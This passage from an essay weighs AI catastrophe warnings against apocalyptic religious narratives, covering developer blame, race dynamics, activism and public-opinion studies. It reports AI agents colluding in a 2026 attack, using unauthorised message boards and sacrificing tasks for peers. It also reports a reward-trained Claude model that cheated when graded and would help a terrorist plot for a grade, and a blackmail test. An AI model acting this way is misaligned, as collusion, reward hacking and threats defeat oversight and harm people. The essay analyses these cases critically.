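The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain in this way. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says she had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. They pressed one another to accept such "sacrifices" in what she calls a very human way, and helped their peers even when they gained nothing. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. The agents may have learned to act like loyal teams from human text, as other models learned to act like villains,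 but the investigation doesn't establish that.

The agents' cooperation also weakens an argument that AI systems would struggle to unite against people because any recruit might expose the plot. Hundreds joined this plot within a few days, but they were not very diverse, since Greenblatt attributes most of the activity to a single unreleased model.

Viewed as an engineering failure, the incident has several obvious causes. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and let them share a system they could communicate through. Greenblatt also mentions that, by OpenAI's account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, which suggests that the behaviour developed well before the attack. The engineering reading explains how the agents got the opportunity and perhaps how they acquired the habit. It doesn't by itself explain what they did with the opportunity, so the indifference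 reading is still useful.

An experiment at Anthropic supports this combination of the two readings. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues published a study of a Claude model that they had trained on the worst tasks they could find, including tasks that encouraged cheating. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, wrote in the headline that the model "did some REALLY bad things". According to Astral Codex Ten, the model cheated and hacked when it thought somebody was grading it, including in a simulation of the conditions before the Hugging Face attack, but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

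This model seems to have learned that anything that earns a good grade is acceptable. It did not become broadly malicious, as the model trained on insecure code did. But a system that will help a terrorist in exchange for a high grade is still dangerous, even if it has no malice toward the victims.

Cotra judges the July attack just as severely, although she doesn't attribute it to hatred. She writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. One reader of her essay thought that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, and that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That is a reasonable description of the motive, but the attack is no less serious, since a system that tries that hard may treat anyone in its way as an obstacle to the task.

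### When the hatred is an imitation

Sceptics can reply that even the most hostile answers are only imitation. The Next Web (2026) applies this argument to the blackmail test. It argues that Claude was trained on many stories about cornered machines, and when the test put it in a similar situation, it produced the words that usually come next. On this view, imitation explains the result, which would be mysterious if the model really had goals of its own.

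The argument that a model is only playing a character is strongest for emergent misalignment, where the toxic feature responds to dubious characters in text and the model answers like a cartoon villain. An actor who plays Iago doesn't hate Othello, but people in the theatre are safe because his sword is a prop and he stops when the play ends. Those safeguards are missing when a language model has access to email or a company's computers. If it predicts that a villain would send a threatening message, and sends it, the recipient is still threatened even though the villain is imaginary.

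Copilot's threats of torture in 2024 were harmless because the chatbot had no way to carry them out. The agents of 2026 can do far more. In Mediafax's report, Curto says the risk is that a model which has learned to be malicious could become extremely effective in the hands of people who want to hurt us, not that AI itself would want to.

Calling a model's hostility imitation also doesn't settle whether the hostility is real. People learn many of their attitudes by copying others, and some eventually hold them sincerely. The imitation argument would be more convincing if someone specified what a model would have to do to count as really hating us, and showed that models don't do it.

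### Does the adversary will evil?

A malicious agent would give something up to cause harm. Questions about bank robbery and dictators can't show whether a model would do this, because it gives up nothing by answering hatefully. A better test would have the model choose between completing its task and hurting someone for no benefit, and would repeat the choice in different settings while varying how much the model must give up. If a model kept choosing harm despite the loss, with no character in the prompt to imitate, that would be strong evidence of a will to evil. The studies of GPT-4o, the blackmail test and the Hugging Face investigation contain nothing like that.

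On present evidence, AI systems do not meet the second condition of the four-part test, which requires an adversary that wills evil. Some models profess hatred after researchers have trained them badly, and others harm or threaten people as a means to an end, but neither amounts to wanting harm for its own sake. A future system that consistently acted like a fictional villain would come much closer to meeting the condition, whatever it felt.

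Nobody can yet read a model's motives directly. The agents in the July attack wrote out their reasoning, but written reasoning may leave out or misrepresent what drives a model's behaviour. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as the graded Claude did. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they had to leave much of it to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry would have to find out, among other things, whether agents took active steps to deceive people, which training caused the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

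## Whether the stories make villains of AI developers

A story can have villains even if its machine has no malice. In Thiel's talk of legionnaires, all the evil was in human beings, and a person who warns about AI could likewise place all the evil in the people who build it. The third part of the four-part test is whether a story divides humanity into the righteous and the wicked.

Critics accuse AI developers of four different things. A wicked developer wants to do harm, or would accept any amount of it for his own gain. A reckless developer knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A self-deceived developer has persuaded himself that the risk isn't there. A trapped developer sees the risk but thinks that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Any of the four might build the same machine, but only the wicked developer clearly belongs with Qumran's children of falsehood.

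### What the accusers allege

Ben Peterson, a military veteran who leads a Christian ministry against suicide in the armed forces, makes the plainest accusation of evil against AI developers. In Crosswalk Headlines' *Could AI Fuel the Great Deception of Matthew 24?*, he says that no technology this powerful has ever come from "such evil people" and calls its makers "the enemies of Christ". He doesn't describe anything a particular developer has done, and he seems to infer the evil from their lack of Christian faith. He judges the makers more harshly than AI itself, which he doesn't oppose. He even says that chatbots, unlike human friends, have no selfish ambition to distract them.

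Yudkowsky and Soares make a different charge in chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", which considers how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligence (*Resources for Chapter 11*). Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, summarizes the book's complaint as that these companies build software they don't understand. An alchemist may be honest and hard-working and still have no tested theory for predicting the results of his experiments. The online supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* likewise criticizes Elon Musk's judgement as an engineer. He wanted a "truth-seeking" AI and got one that he called too eager to please, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that retraining it on cleaner data will fix the underlying problem.

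In another supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask why anyone would build a machine that would kill its builders too. They answer that inventors have often harmed themselves. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury during decades of alchemy, and the rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. They also think AI researchers have become used to risks that would appal other engineers. Bridge designers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, which is at least 10,000 times the bridge designers' limit.

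Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives who say such things don't fully believe them, because they talk about the end of the world without grief or horror. They therefore allege recklessness and self-deception, partly caused by the race. But they deny that AI has "especially reckless people at the helm", and they call the pattern normal human behaviour with unusually dire consequences. Critics can also call developers reckless without expecting an apocalypse. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, uses the word for the OpenAI experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack.

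PauseAI, a protest movement founded in the Netherlands in 2023, mostly describes developers as trapped. It writes on its website that the companies are in a "race to the bottom" that is "simply the result of market dynamics". The movement doesn't expect any single company or country to stop by itself, according to its *Theory of Change*, so it campaigns for a treaty. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* rejects personal attacks as unethical, even if they would help the cause. It also mentions that the movement's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the industry.

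Stop AI, a smaller group whose founders had been involved in PauseAI, wants a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In a statement reprinted by Techdirt, its co-founder Sam Kirchner said that letting OpenAI build a superintelligence would be "equivalent to allowing the murder" of everyone on earth. An organiser writing in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* more mildly criticises "the recklessness of AI corporations". The group planned to plead necessity in court, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. The defence doesn't require the people responsible for that harm to be wicked.

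### The quarrel over the word "evil"

Some people who fear AI think this restraint is a mistake. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2025) argues that humans morally judge people, not abstractions such as runaway competition. Parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, so he thinks nobody will believe campaigners who say that AI could kill every child but stay friendly with its builders. He wants campaigners to call developers "the Bad Guys" and "traitors to our species", and he includes people who work on safety at AI companies.

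Miller says that after months of shame and ostracism, the traitors could redeem themselves by exposing their former employers and joining the fight against superintelligence. This softens his position less than it may seem, because preachers who believe in a war between God and Satan also call on sinners to repent. His essay still divides people into two camps about as clearly as any secular text on AI.

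One reader answered Miller with a story from the Talmud. Some hooligans were tormenting Rabbi Meir, and he prayed for them to die. His wife Beruriah corrected him, saying that the psalm he relied on asks for sins to cease, not sinners. Her rule is to judge what people do, instead of sorting people into good and evil as ethical dualism does. The reader would call a company's goal evil and tell a researcher that his work is evil, but wouldn't conclude that the researcher is evil. He reserves that judgement mainly for people who have thought about the killing of everyone and endorse it.

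An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller wants to stigmatize, said in the discussion that he works there because he takes the risk seriously. Other commenters had been discussing Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the Nazi death camps. The researcher, who lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust, called comparisons with Nazis abhorrent. He doubted that such treatment would persuade anyone. Miller replies to such critics that a decade of polite conversation hasn't worked either.

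The same quarrel divided PauseAI in 2026, when the international organisation withdrew its support from PauseAI US and its leader, Holly Elmore. The organisation said in a statement, quoted in the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, "We do not make humans the problem. The problem is their actions." Elmore had written that it is wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. Several commenters found PauseAI's distinction unconvincing because actions are some of the best evidence of a person's character.

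Elmore had also called for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees. One commenter thought this amounted to a call for state violence. Another replied that civilized people use trials instead of violence, and suggested a charge of reckless endangerment under existing law. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to be hurt. So even a demand for punishment can be based on recklessness, although the word "Nuremberg" suggests a much worse kind of guilt.

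### A race with no villain in it

Two companies can create a danger that neither wants. In this invented example, each company scores the possible outcomes by how good they are for it, counting profit, influence and safety together.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 8 | 2 |
| **Company races** | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the company scores 2 points more by racing. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and score 4, although both would prefer to slow down together and score 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

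A rule can change the result without changing anybody's character. If a treaty imposed a penalty worth 3 points on any company that raced, racing would score 7 against a slow rival and 1 against a fast one, so slowing down would be better in both cases.

Executives who really fear a catastrophe would fill in the table differently, because winning the race might kill them too. Suppose racing while a rival slows down scores only 6. A company would then slow down if it were sure its rival would too, and with these numbers it should slow down whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. The obstacle is distrust, so inspections that let each company see what the other was doing might be enough, even without a penalty.

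Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this explains part of what is happening, but they think people who like game theory exaggerate it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that AI researchers now say China would build superintelligence if they didn't, but they didn't say this when OpenAI began. The table also starts with two companies already racing, so it doesn't show why their founders entered. Musk, who had warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in 2025 that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. The 10 points for winning may include a great deal of money and fame. A developer who risks other people's lives for those rewards is trapped partly by his own desires.

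### Moloch

In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named traps of this kind after Moloch, the demon that Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* blames for the cruelty of industrial society. In the Bible, Moloch is a foreign god to whom people sacrifice their children.

In one of Alexander's examples, a lake has a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. Then somebody invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses it, each earns $700. But an owner who stops using his filter earns $999 while the others earn $699, which gives them a reason to copy him. The lake ends up as dirty as before, although every owner was better off when it was clean.

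On the surface, Alexander's imagery is more dualistic than a nickname for bad incentives needs to be. He gives Moloch an opponent, Elua, a god from Jacqueline Carey's fantasy novels who stands for love, art and the other things that competition destroys. He hopes people will build a superintelligence on Elua's side that can kill Moloch.

But Moloch is a figure of speech and doesn't will anything. Alexander writes that "nobody literally thinks an ancient Carthaginian demon causes everything", and that imagining the system as an agent helps people see how little it resembles one. In Norbert Wiener's terms, he describes an Augustinian evil in Manichaean language. The essay also has no camp of the wicked, since the fish farmers all serve Moloch and all suffer for it, and the ending is uncertain. Moloch therefore fails three parts of the test.

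Miller noticed that blaming Moloch for building a dangerous machine makes it easy to forget that particular people approved the budget. Alexander's farmers are better off when they remove their filters, but each of them still chooses to do so.

### Insiders who want to slow down

Many of the people Miller would count as enemies agree with much of his warning. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 appeal for slower development, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down that September. In May 2026 Anthropic's Chris Olah stood beside Pope Leo XIV at the launch of the encyclical on AI. In an opinion article, Wagman (2026) quotes Olah's admission that AI companies work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and Amodei's remark that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

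People also move between the camps. PauseAI's staff include former developers, and some people who fear AI take jobs at AI companies to try to make it safer. A story about two opposing camps can include an occasional traitor or convert, but it can't easily include someone who builds the technology while also campaigning for limits on it.

Critics answer that developers like these are more to blame. In the dispute over PauseAI US, one commenter argued that advancing a dangerous technology doesn't by itself make someone a bad person, but doing so while knowing it is wrong does. The law often treats risk similarly. A driver who never notices his brakes are failing may be negligent, but one who notices and drives past a school anyway is reckless. By this standard, an executive who says the danger is 25 percent and keeps building is worse than one who sincerely thinks it is zero.

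This is a powerful argument, but if people blame executives more for admitting a danger, executives have a reason to deny it, and the public loses some of its best-informed witnesses. The argument also assumes that the developer's work increases the danger. Developers who warn usually believe that someone less careful would take their place and that a leading company can influence how others behave. Leaving might make things worse if they are right, but if their presence mainly speeds up the race, they are more to blame because their warnings show they knew of the danger.

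Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given company, but there is some evidence about whether a developer is really trapped in the race. A company that wants to escape should support rules that bind itself as well as its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *Making Sense of the Death Race* that people who dread both an American and a Chinese superintelligence would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Amodei's call for slowing down partly answers this criticism, but it doesn't answer critics who think he should have stopped building first.

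### Andreessen's list of enemies

Opponents of slowing AI development have villains too. A section of Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) called "The Enemy" describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

Andreessen says that these enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". His distinction is close to Beruriah's, and he invites people who hold the bad ideas to change their minds. Elsewhere in the manifesto he is less careful, writing that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Kirchner used the same word about letting OpenAI continue. Each man is referring to the deaths he expects if the other side gets its way. Even if one of them were right about the deaths, calling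 the policy "murder" would leave open whether anybody intended them.

People who want the same policy can also cast one another as villains. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that work on it should stop. But it calls them "no friends of humanity", because they hope to build a safe superintelligence eventually and would welcome another kind of being succeeding our species. It favours a permanent ban, as Stop AI does. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore hard to place in a story with only two camps. Miller's enemies are the developers, Andreessen's include people who talk about existential risk, and Truthdig distrusts both groups.

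### Threats and an attack in San Francisco

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, written for Fortune, that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader of Stop AI, and was still missing the following April. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI said that he had "betrayed our core values" and that it remained committed to nonviolence.

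On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who allegedly also tried to smash the doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Goldman reports that he had written on PauseAI's public Discord server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and says he then stopped posting.

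Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages in about two years, none of which explicitly called for violence, and that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. It argues that peaceful movements give frightened people an alternative to acting alone in desperation.

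Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Fortune that apocalyptic language can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, objected to lumping peaceful campaigners together with extremists. He thinks that ignoring people's concerns about technology can itself cause resentment and, at the margins, violence. Two cases are too few to settle which of them is right, and neither establishes that the accused man saw developers as evil. The message about midnight expresses urgency but doesn't mention an enemy.

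Violence would be wrong however people explain the danger, but their explanation could still affect what they think it would achieve. Someone who regards Altman as the evil source of the threat might imagine that hurting him would remove it. If the danger comes from a race between developers, violence also looks useless, because a competitor would carry on. A reader of PauseAI's essay on respectful dialogue made this argument, writing that violence would not solve "the problem: the race".

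### The devil shift

In a 1987 study of environmental disputes around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, the political scientists Paul Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin found that participants tended to judge their opponents' motives and behaviour more harshly, and to rate their power higher, than others in the same policy community did. The further apart the two sides' beliefs were, the larger the distortion. They called this the devil shift. One explanation is that people remember defeats better than victories, so the other side seems to win more often than it does.

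The debate about AI offers plenty of material for such a study. Andreessen sees a campaign against technology that has lasted sixty years, and Woodhouse, in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, guesses that the novelist Paul Kingsnorth would say of Thiel much what Thiel says of his critics. But examples of harsh language don't measure the effect, and nobody appears to have published a study that measures it in AI politics. Researchers could ask developers, campaigners, investors and officials to rate one another's motives and influence, then compare each side's ratings of its opponents with the ratings those opponents get from everyone else. They would have to interpret the ratings of influence carefully, because AI companies are far richer than PauseAI, and a campaigner who says so isn't distorting anything.

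Whether a story meets the third part of the test depends on who is telling it. Peterson's and Miller's accounts meet it. Andreessen disowns the division into good and bad people but writes as if he partly believed it. The warnings of Yudkowsky and Soares don't meet it, and neither do PauseAI's, because they describe developers as ordinary people who are deceiving themselves, have grown used to danger or can't stop alone. Critics are therefore right that some people who fear AI divide humanity into good and bad people, but the fear doesn't require this division. The movement's best-known book rejects it, and PauseAI broke with its American branch partly over it.

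## What a resemblance to religious stories proves, and what the framing does to audiences

Most warnings about AI fail the four-part test, but they have much in common with apocalyptic religion. They foretell the end of the human world and call on people to change course, and some include a deceiver. Many critics think this likeness is itself a reason to doubt the warnings.

### From resemblance to doubt

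Thelot draws the conclusion most directly. He calls the prophesied AI apocalypse "no different than the ones of yesteryears" and infers that it should matter less to policymakers. He mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the end of the world was near, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The implied argument is that such predictions have always been wrong, so this one probably is too.

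A record of failed predictions is weaker evidence against human extinction than it looks. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so survivors will always find that every such prediction failed, however great the danger was. The record is better evidence about smaller disasters, such as the collapse of a civilization, which leave people alive to write about them.

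A student of philosophy and religious studies avoids part of this problem by comparing the methods as well as the outcomes of AI warnings, evangelical predictions of the end times and climate scientists' warnings. Climate science also predicts disaster, but anyone can check its models. Of 17 models published between 1970 and 2000, all projected warming and ten matched the rate that later occurred. AI researchers have a worse record of keeping their promises. For example, a Japanese project cost $850 million and ended quietly in 1992. The student is 95% sure that the parallel with religion is real and thinks it should make AI warnings less credible, but doesn't know by how much. The student still considers AI a serious danger.

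Readers of the student's argument found two weaknesses in it. First, the climate models succeeded at predicting temperatures, but neither field has a record of predicting catastrophes. Second, the old failed forecasts about AI overestimated progress, while many recent forecasts have underestimated it. For example, AI improved on standard tests significantly faster than forecasters expected.

A more general reply is that the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun from a single point, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis. They were right about the resemblance, but most of them accepted the theory after radio astronomers in the 1960s detected radiation left over from the early universe.

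If people believed in AI catastrophe only because they had absorbed the Book of Revelation, learning where the belief came from would remove their reason for holding it. But the case for the danger also includes arguments about what an AI's goals would lead it to do and tests on real models, and a critic has to answer those separately.

### The appetite for doom

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, makes a better argument for suspicion, based on why people believe such stories. He thinks the public's demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. He dates this demand to the end of the First World War, when writers and politicians began to fear that new weapons would destroy civilization. In 1932 T. A. Rickard, a historian of mining, worried that civilization would fall to "a demon it might invoke but could not exorcise". Elon Musk used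 almost the same image for AI in 2014.

Landau-Taylor finds the same pattern in later fears of radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming. Intellectuals begin with a sound argument that something could destroy civilization if it went far enough. Some of them then make a vivid case, on weaker grounds, that this will happen within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the vivid case without its caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, though usually no one has refuted the original argument.

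He doesn't trace any of this to Revelation. In his view, the old Christian movements only "rhyme a little bit" with modern fears, because they expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia. He has in mind the story of an industrial civilization brought down by its own hubris, which doesn't require an evil power. So people could be too ready to believe in AI catastrophe even if the good-against-evil reading is wrong.

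If people would believe in an AI catastrophe whether or not it was likely, the number of believers is weak evidence of the danger. Anyone who worries about AI mainly because many others do should therefore worry less, but this gives no reason to worry less to someone who has checked the arguments. Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. The same suspicion applies to hopes about AI, such as the promise that it will abolish death, which appeals to a wish at least as old as the fear of the end of the world. A government that discounts the warnings because they appeal to an old fear should discount such promises too.

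Landau-Taylor's list of failed predictions is less damning than it appears, because people may have prevented some of the disasters. By his own account, most wealthy countries required cleaner industry in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. He credits industry's ability to solve problems, but governments probably would not have passed those laws without warnings. Counting such warnings as false would mean counting Jonah's as false too, although Nineveh was spared because its people heeded him.

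### How much a resemblance is worth

An example with invented numbers can show what must be true for the argument from resemblance to work. Suppose that 10% of warnings about some great danger are true, and that 80% of false warnings resemble apocalypse stories, perhaps because people who invent or exaggerate dangers borrow from familiar stories, while only 60% of true warnings do. A thousand warnings would then divide as follows.

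| | True warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Resemble an apocalypse | 60 | 720 |
| Don't resemble one | 40 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Of the 780 warnings that resemble an apocalypse, 60 are true, so the resemblance lowers the probability that a warning is true slightly, from 10% to about 7.7%. If both rates were 80%, then 80 of the 800 apocalyptic warnings would be true, and the resemblance would leave the probability at 10%.

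The resemblance would bring the probability down to 1% only if false warnings resembled an apocalypse eleven times as often as true ones. This is hard to believe of warnings about human extinction, because anyone who gives one, true or false, has to describe the end of the human world and will probably ask people to do something about it.

Nobody knows the actual rates. To estimate them, researchers would need a large collection of past warnings, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and readers who judged the resemblance without knowing the outcome. They would also need a rule for classifying warnings of disasters that people prevented. Since there are no true warnings of extinction to study, they would have to rely on wars, epidemics and financial crises. Thelot's Wikipedia list contains only predictions of the end of the world, so it can't show how often true warnings of other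 disasters sounded apocalyptic.

Measuring each kind of resemblance separately would also help. A call to repent might be equally common in true and false warnings, while a promise that the righteous will certainly win might be much more common in false ones. Most AI warnings make no such promise, so a critic couldn't use that difference against them.

Even a reliable estimate might not support Thelot's advice to policymakers, because a government that would act on a 10% chance of extinction would surely also act on a 7.7% chance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public debate handles risk, is named for the principle that the larger the possible harm, the smaller the probability that should make people pay attention. The paper argues that people who want to set the extinction question aside overlook such basic points about managing risk. One of its targets is a *Washington Post*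 article whose sources complained that the warnings "sound closer to a religion than research".

A sceptic can answer that 10% is far too high to begin with, but their low final estimate would then come mostly from the low starting figure. In the example, the resemblance reduces the odds by only a quarter, wherever they start.

### Finding Anthropic in Revelation

The rates also depend on how hard someone looks for a resemblance. Scott Alexander's parody *My Antichrist Lecture* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) matches the symbols of Revelation to the AI industry. Alexander decides that the Beast must be an AI company because the Beast makes an image speak. To match its seven heads, he looks for a company with seven chief executives or presidents, finds none, and counts co-founders instead, which leads him to Anthropic. He also gives Anthropic the Beast's ten horns, because investors call a start-up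 worth more than $10 billion a "decacorn".

The heads must bear names of blasphemy. Alexander reads the co-founder Tom Brown's name as "dark twin", a name for the Devil, because Thomas means "twin" and brown once meant "dark". He finds blasphemy in all seven names with help from Hebrew, Greek, Persian, German and Gaelic. He puts the chance that a random person has a blasphemous name at 1%, which makes the chance of seven such names by coincidence one in a hundred trillion.

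His arithmetic is correct, but the 1% is absurd. The relevant figure is how often an interpreter this inventive could find blasphemy in a name. If he could do it with 90% of names, he would succeed with all seven about 48% of the time. He also had four companies to choose from, and he decided what the heads stood for only after seeing which count would fit.

Alexander fills the other roles in his joke just as easily. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, is the woman clothed with the sun, because she wears yellow and stands in front of a flag with twelve stars. She represents Europe's regulation of AI, which is on the side of good. Marc Andreessen, who doesn't want to restrain AI, is the dragon and the Antichrist, partly because his firm's nickname, a16z, runs from A to Z like "Alpha and Omega". Thiel, by contrast, found the Antichrist's helpers among people who want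 to restrain AI.

If someone this determined can fit almost any story to Revelation, true and false warnings will resemble it equally often, and the resemblance won't be evidence either way. But the parody doesn't discredit every comparison. Thelot compares the order of events and the roles people play, which leaves less room for invention than puns on surnames do. A comparison is more informative when its criteria are fixed beforehand and some stories fail to meet them.

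Thelot uses his comparison better at the end of his essay, where he points out that apocalyptic stories sort people into the saved and the lost. He asks who would be saved by a technology whose leading visionaries are mostly Western men with libertarian views, when facial recognition already misidentifies Black and brown faces. This is a good question for anyone who promises a digital paradise, whether or not the promise resembles the Bible. It applies less well to the warnings, because in those the machine kills everyone, including the rich.

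### Audiences that already expect the end

Whether or not the resemblance proves anything, it could affect how people respond, because many Americans already believe in an apocalypse unrelated to AI. Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is ‘living in the end times’* reports that in an April 2022 survey of 10,156 adults, 39% said that we are living in the end times and 58% said that we aren't. The share who agreed was 76% among Protestants in the historically Black tradition, 63% among evangelicals, 27% among Catholics and 23% among people with no religious affiliation.

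People who believe in the end times don't always expect them to finish soon. In a Pew survey, only 10% of respondents thought Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime. Twenty percent expected him to return after the world had sunk to a low point, while 3% expected him after a high point of peace and prosperity. The larger group may find it natural to hear that technology is making things worse, but the survey can't show whether they do, because Pew asked about the environment and reports nothing about AI.

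Matthew Billet led a psychological study of beliefs about the end of the world. Nearly a third of its main sample of 1,409 Americans expected the world to end within their lifetime, according to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary from the University of British Columbia. Billet and his colleagues measured five aspects of such beliefs: how near the end is, whether people will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural power will cause it, how much influence a person feels over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

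Each participant then judged one of five kinds of global danger. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, explains that unregulated AI was classed as a technological danger. People who thought the end was near saw the dangers as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against them. People who thought humans would cause the end also took the dangers more seriously, while those who expected a divine power to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures.

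StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-the-world beliefs accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the dangers were and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. These figures are sizeable for research on attitudes, but they combine all five kinds of danger. If the groups were equal in size, only about 280 people answered about technology, a category that also included disinformation.

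The results suggest that a preacher who tells a congregation that AI is the image of the Beast might weaken their interest in preventing disaster, because people who believe in a story that God controls tend to be less interested in extreme efforts to prevent it. Support for action is associated with the kind of story a campaigner tells when she says that people are building the danger and could stop. The study was observational, however, so it can't show that either speaker would change anybody's mind. Support for "extreme measures" isn't always desirable either, since the survey's examples included martial law and overthrowing the government as well as spending 10% of American output on the problem.

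People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme measures against the dangers, which puzzled the researchers. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can face threats that distress others. That might describe some AI developers as well as some believers, though the study didn't examine developers.

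### What people imagine AI doing

Few people mention AI unprompted as a cause of extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. About 9% listed AI, roughly as many as listed natural disasters. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). The survey predates the incidents of 2026, and the figure for AI may well be higher now. But a more recent report, *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026), describes an online study in which most people were fairly optimistic about AI and rejected extreme negative views of it.

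In an American survey, 59% agreed with a 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up on the reasons for disagreement, about 23% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% said that AI would remain under our control. Only 5% said it couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough. If most doubters had been dismissing the idea of a hateful robot as ridiculous, we would expect many more of them to say that machines have no feelings.

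We can't tell from these answers what the people who are afraid have in mind. Someone who lists AI as a cause of extinction might picture Skynet, the paperclip machine or a faulty missile-warning system. Films and television probably influence what people imagine. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate about AI risk, cites evidence that popular series such as *Black Mirror* affect public discussion of technology.

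### What doomsday headlines change

Critics often say that AI catastrophe stories distract people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday for this reason. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Some people read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

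The doomsday headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising their ratings on a five-point scale by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question in the third study gave a weaker result that could have been chance. Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently. In the second study, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third study, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. In every group of that study, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

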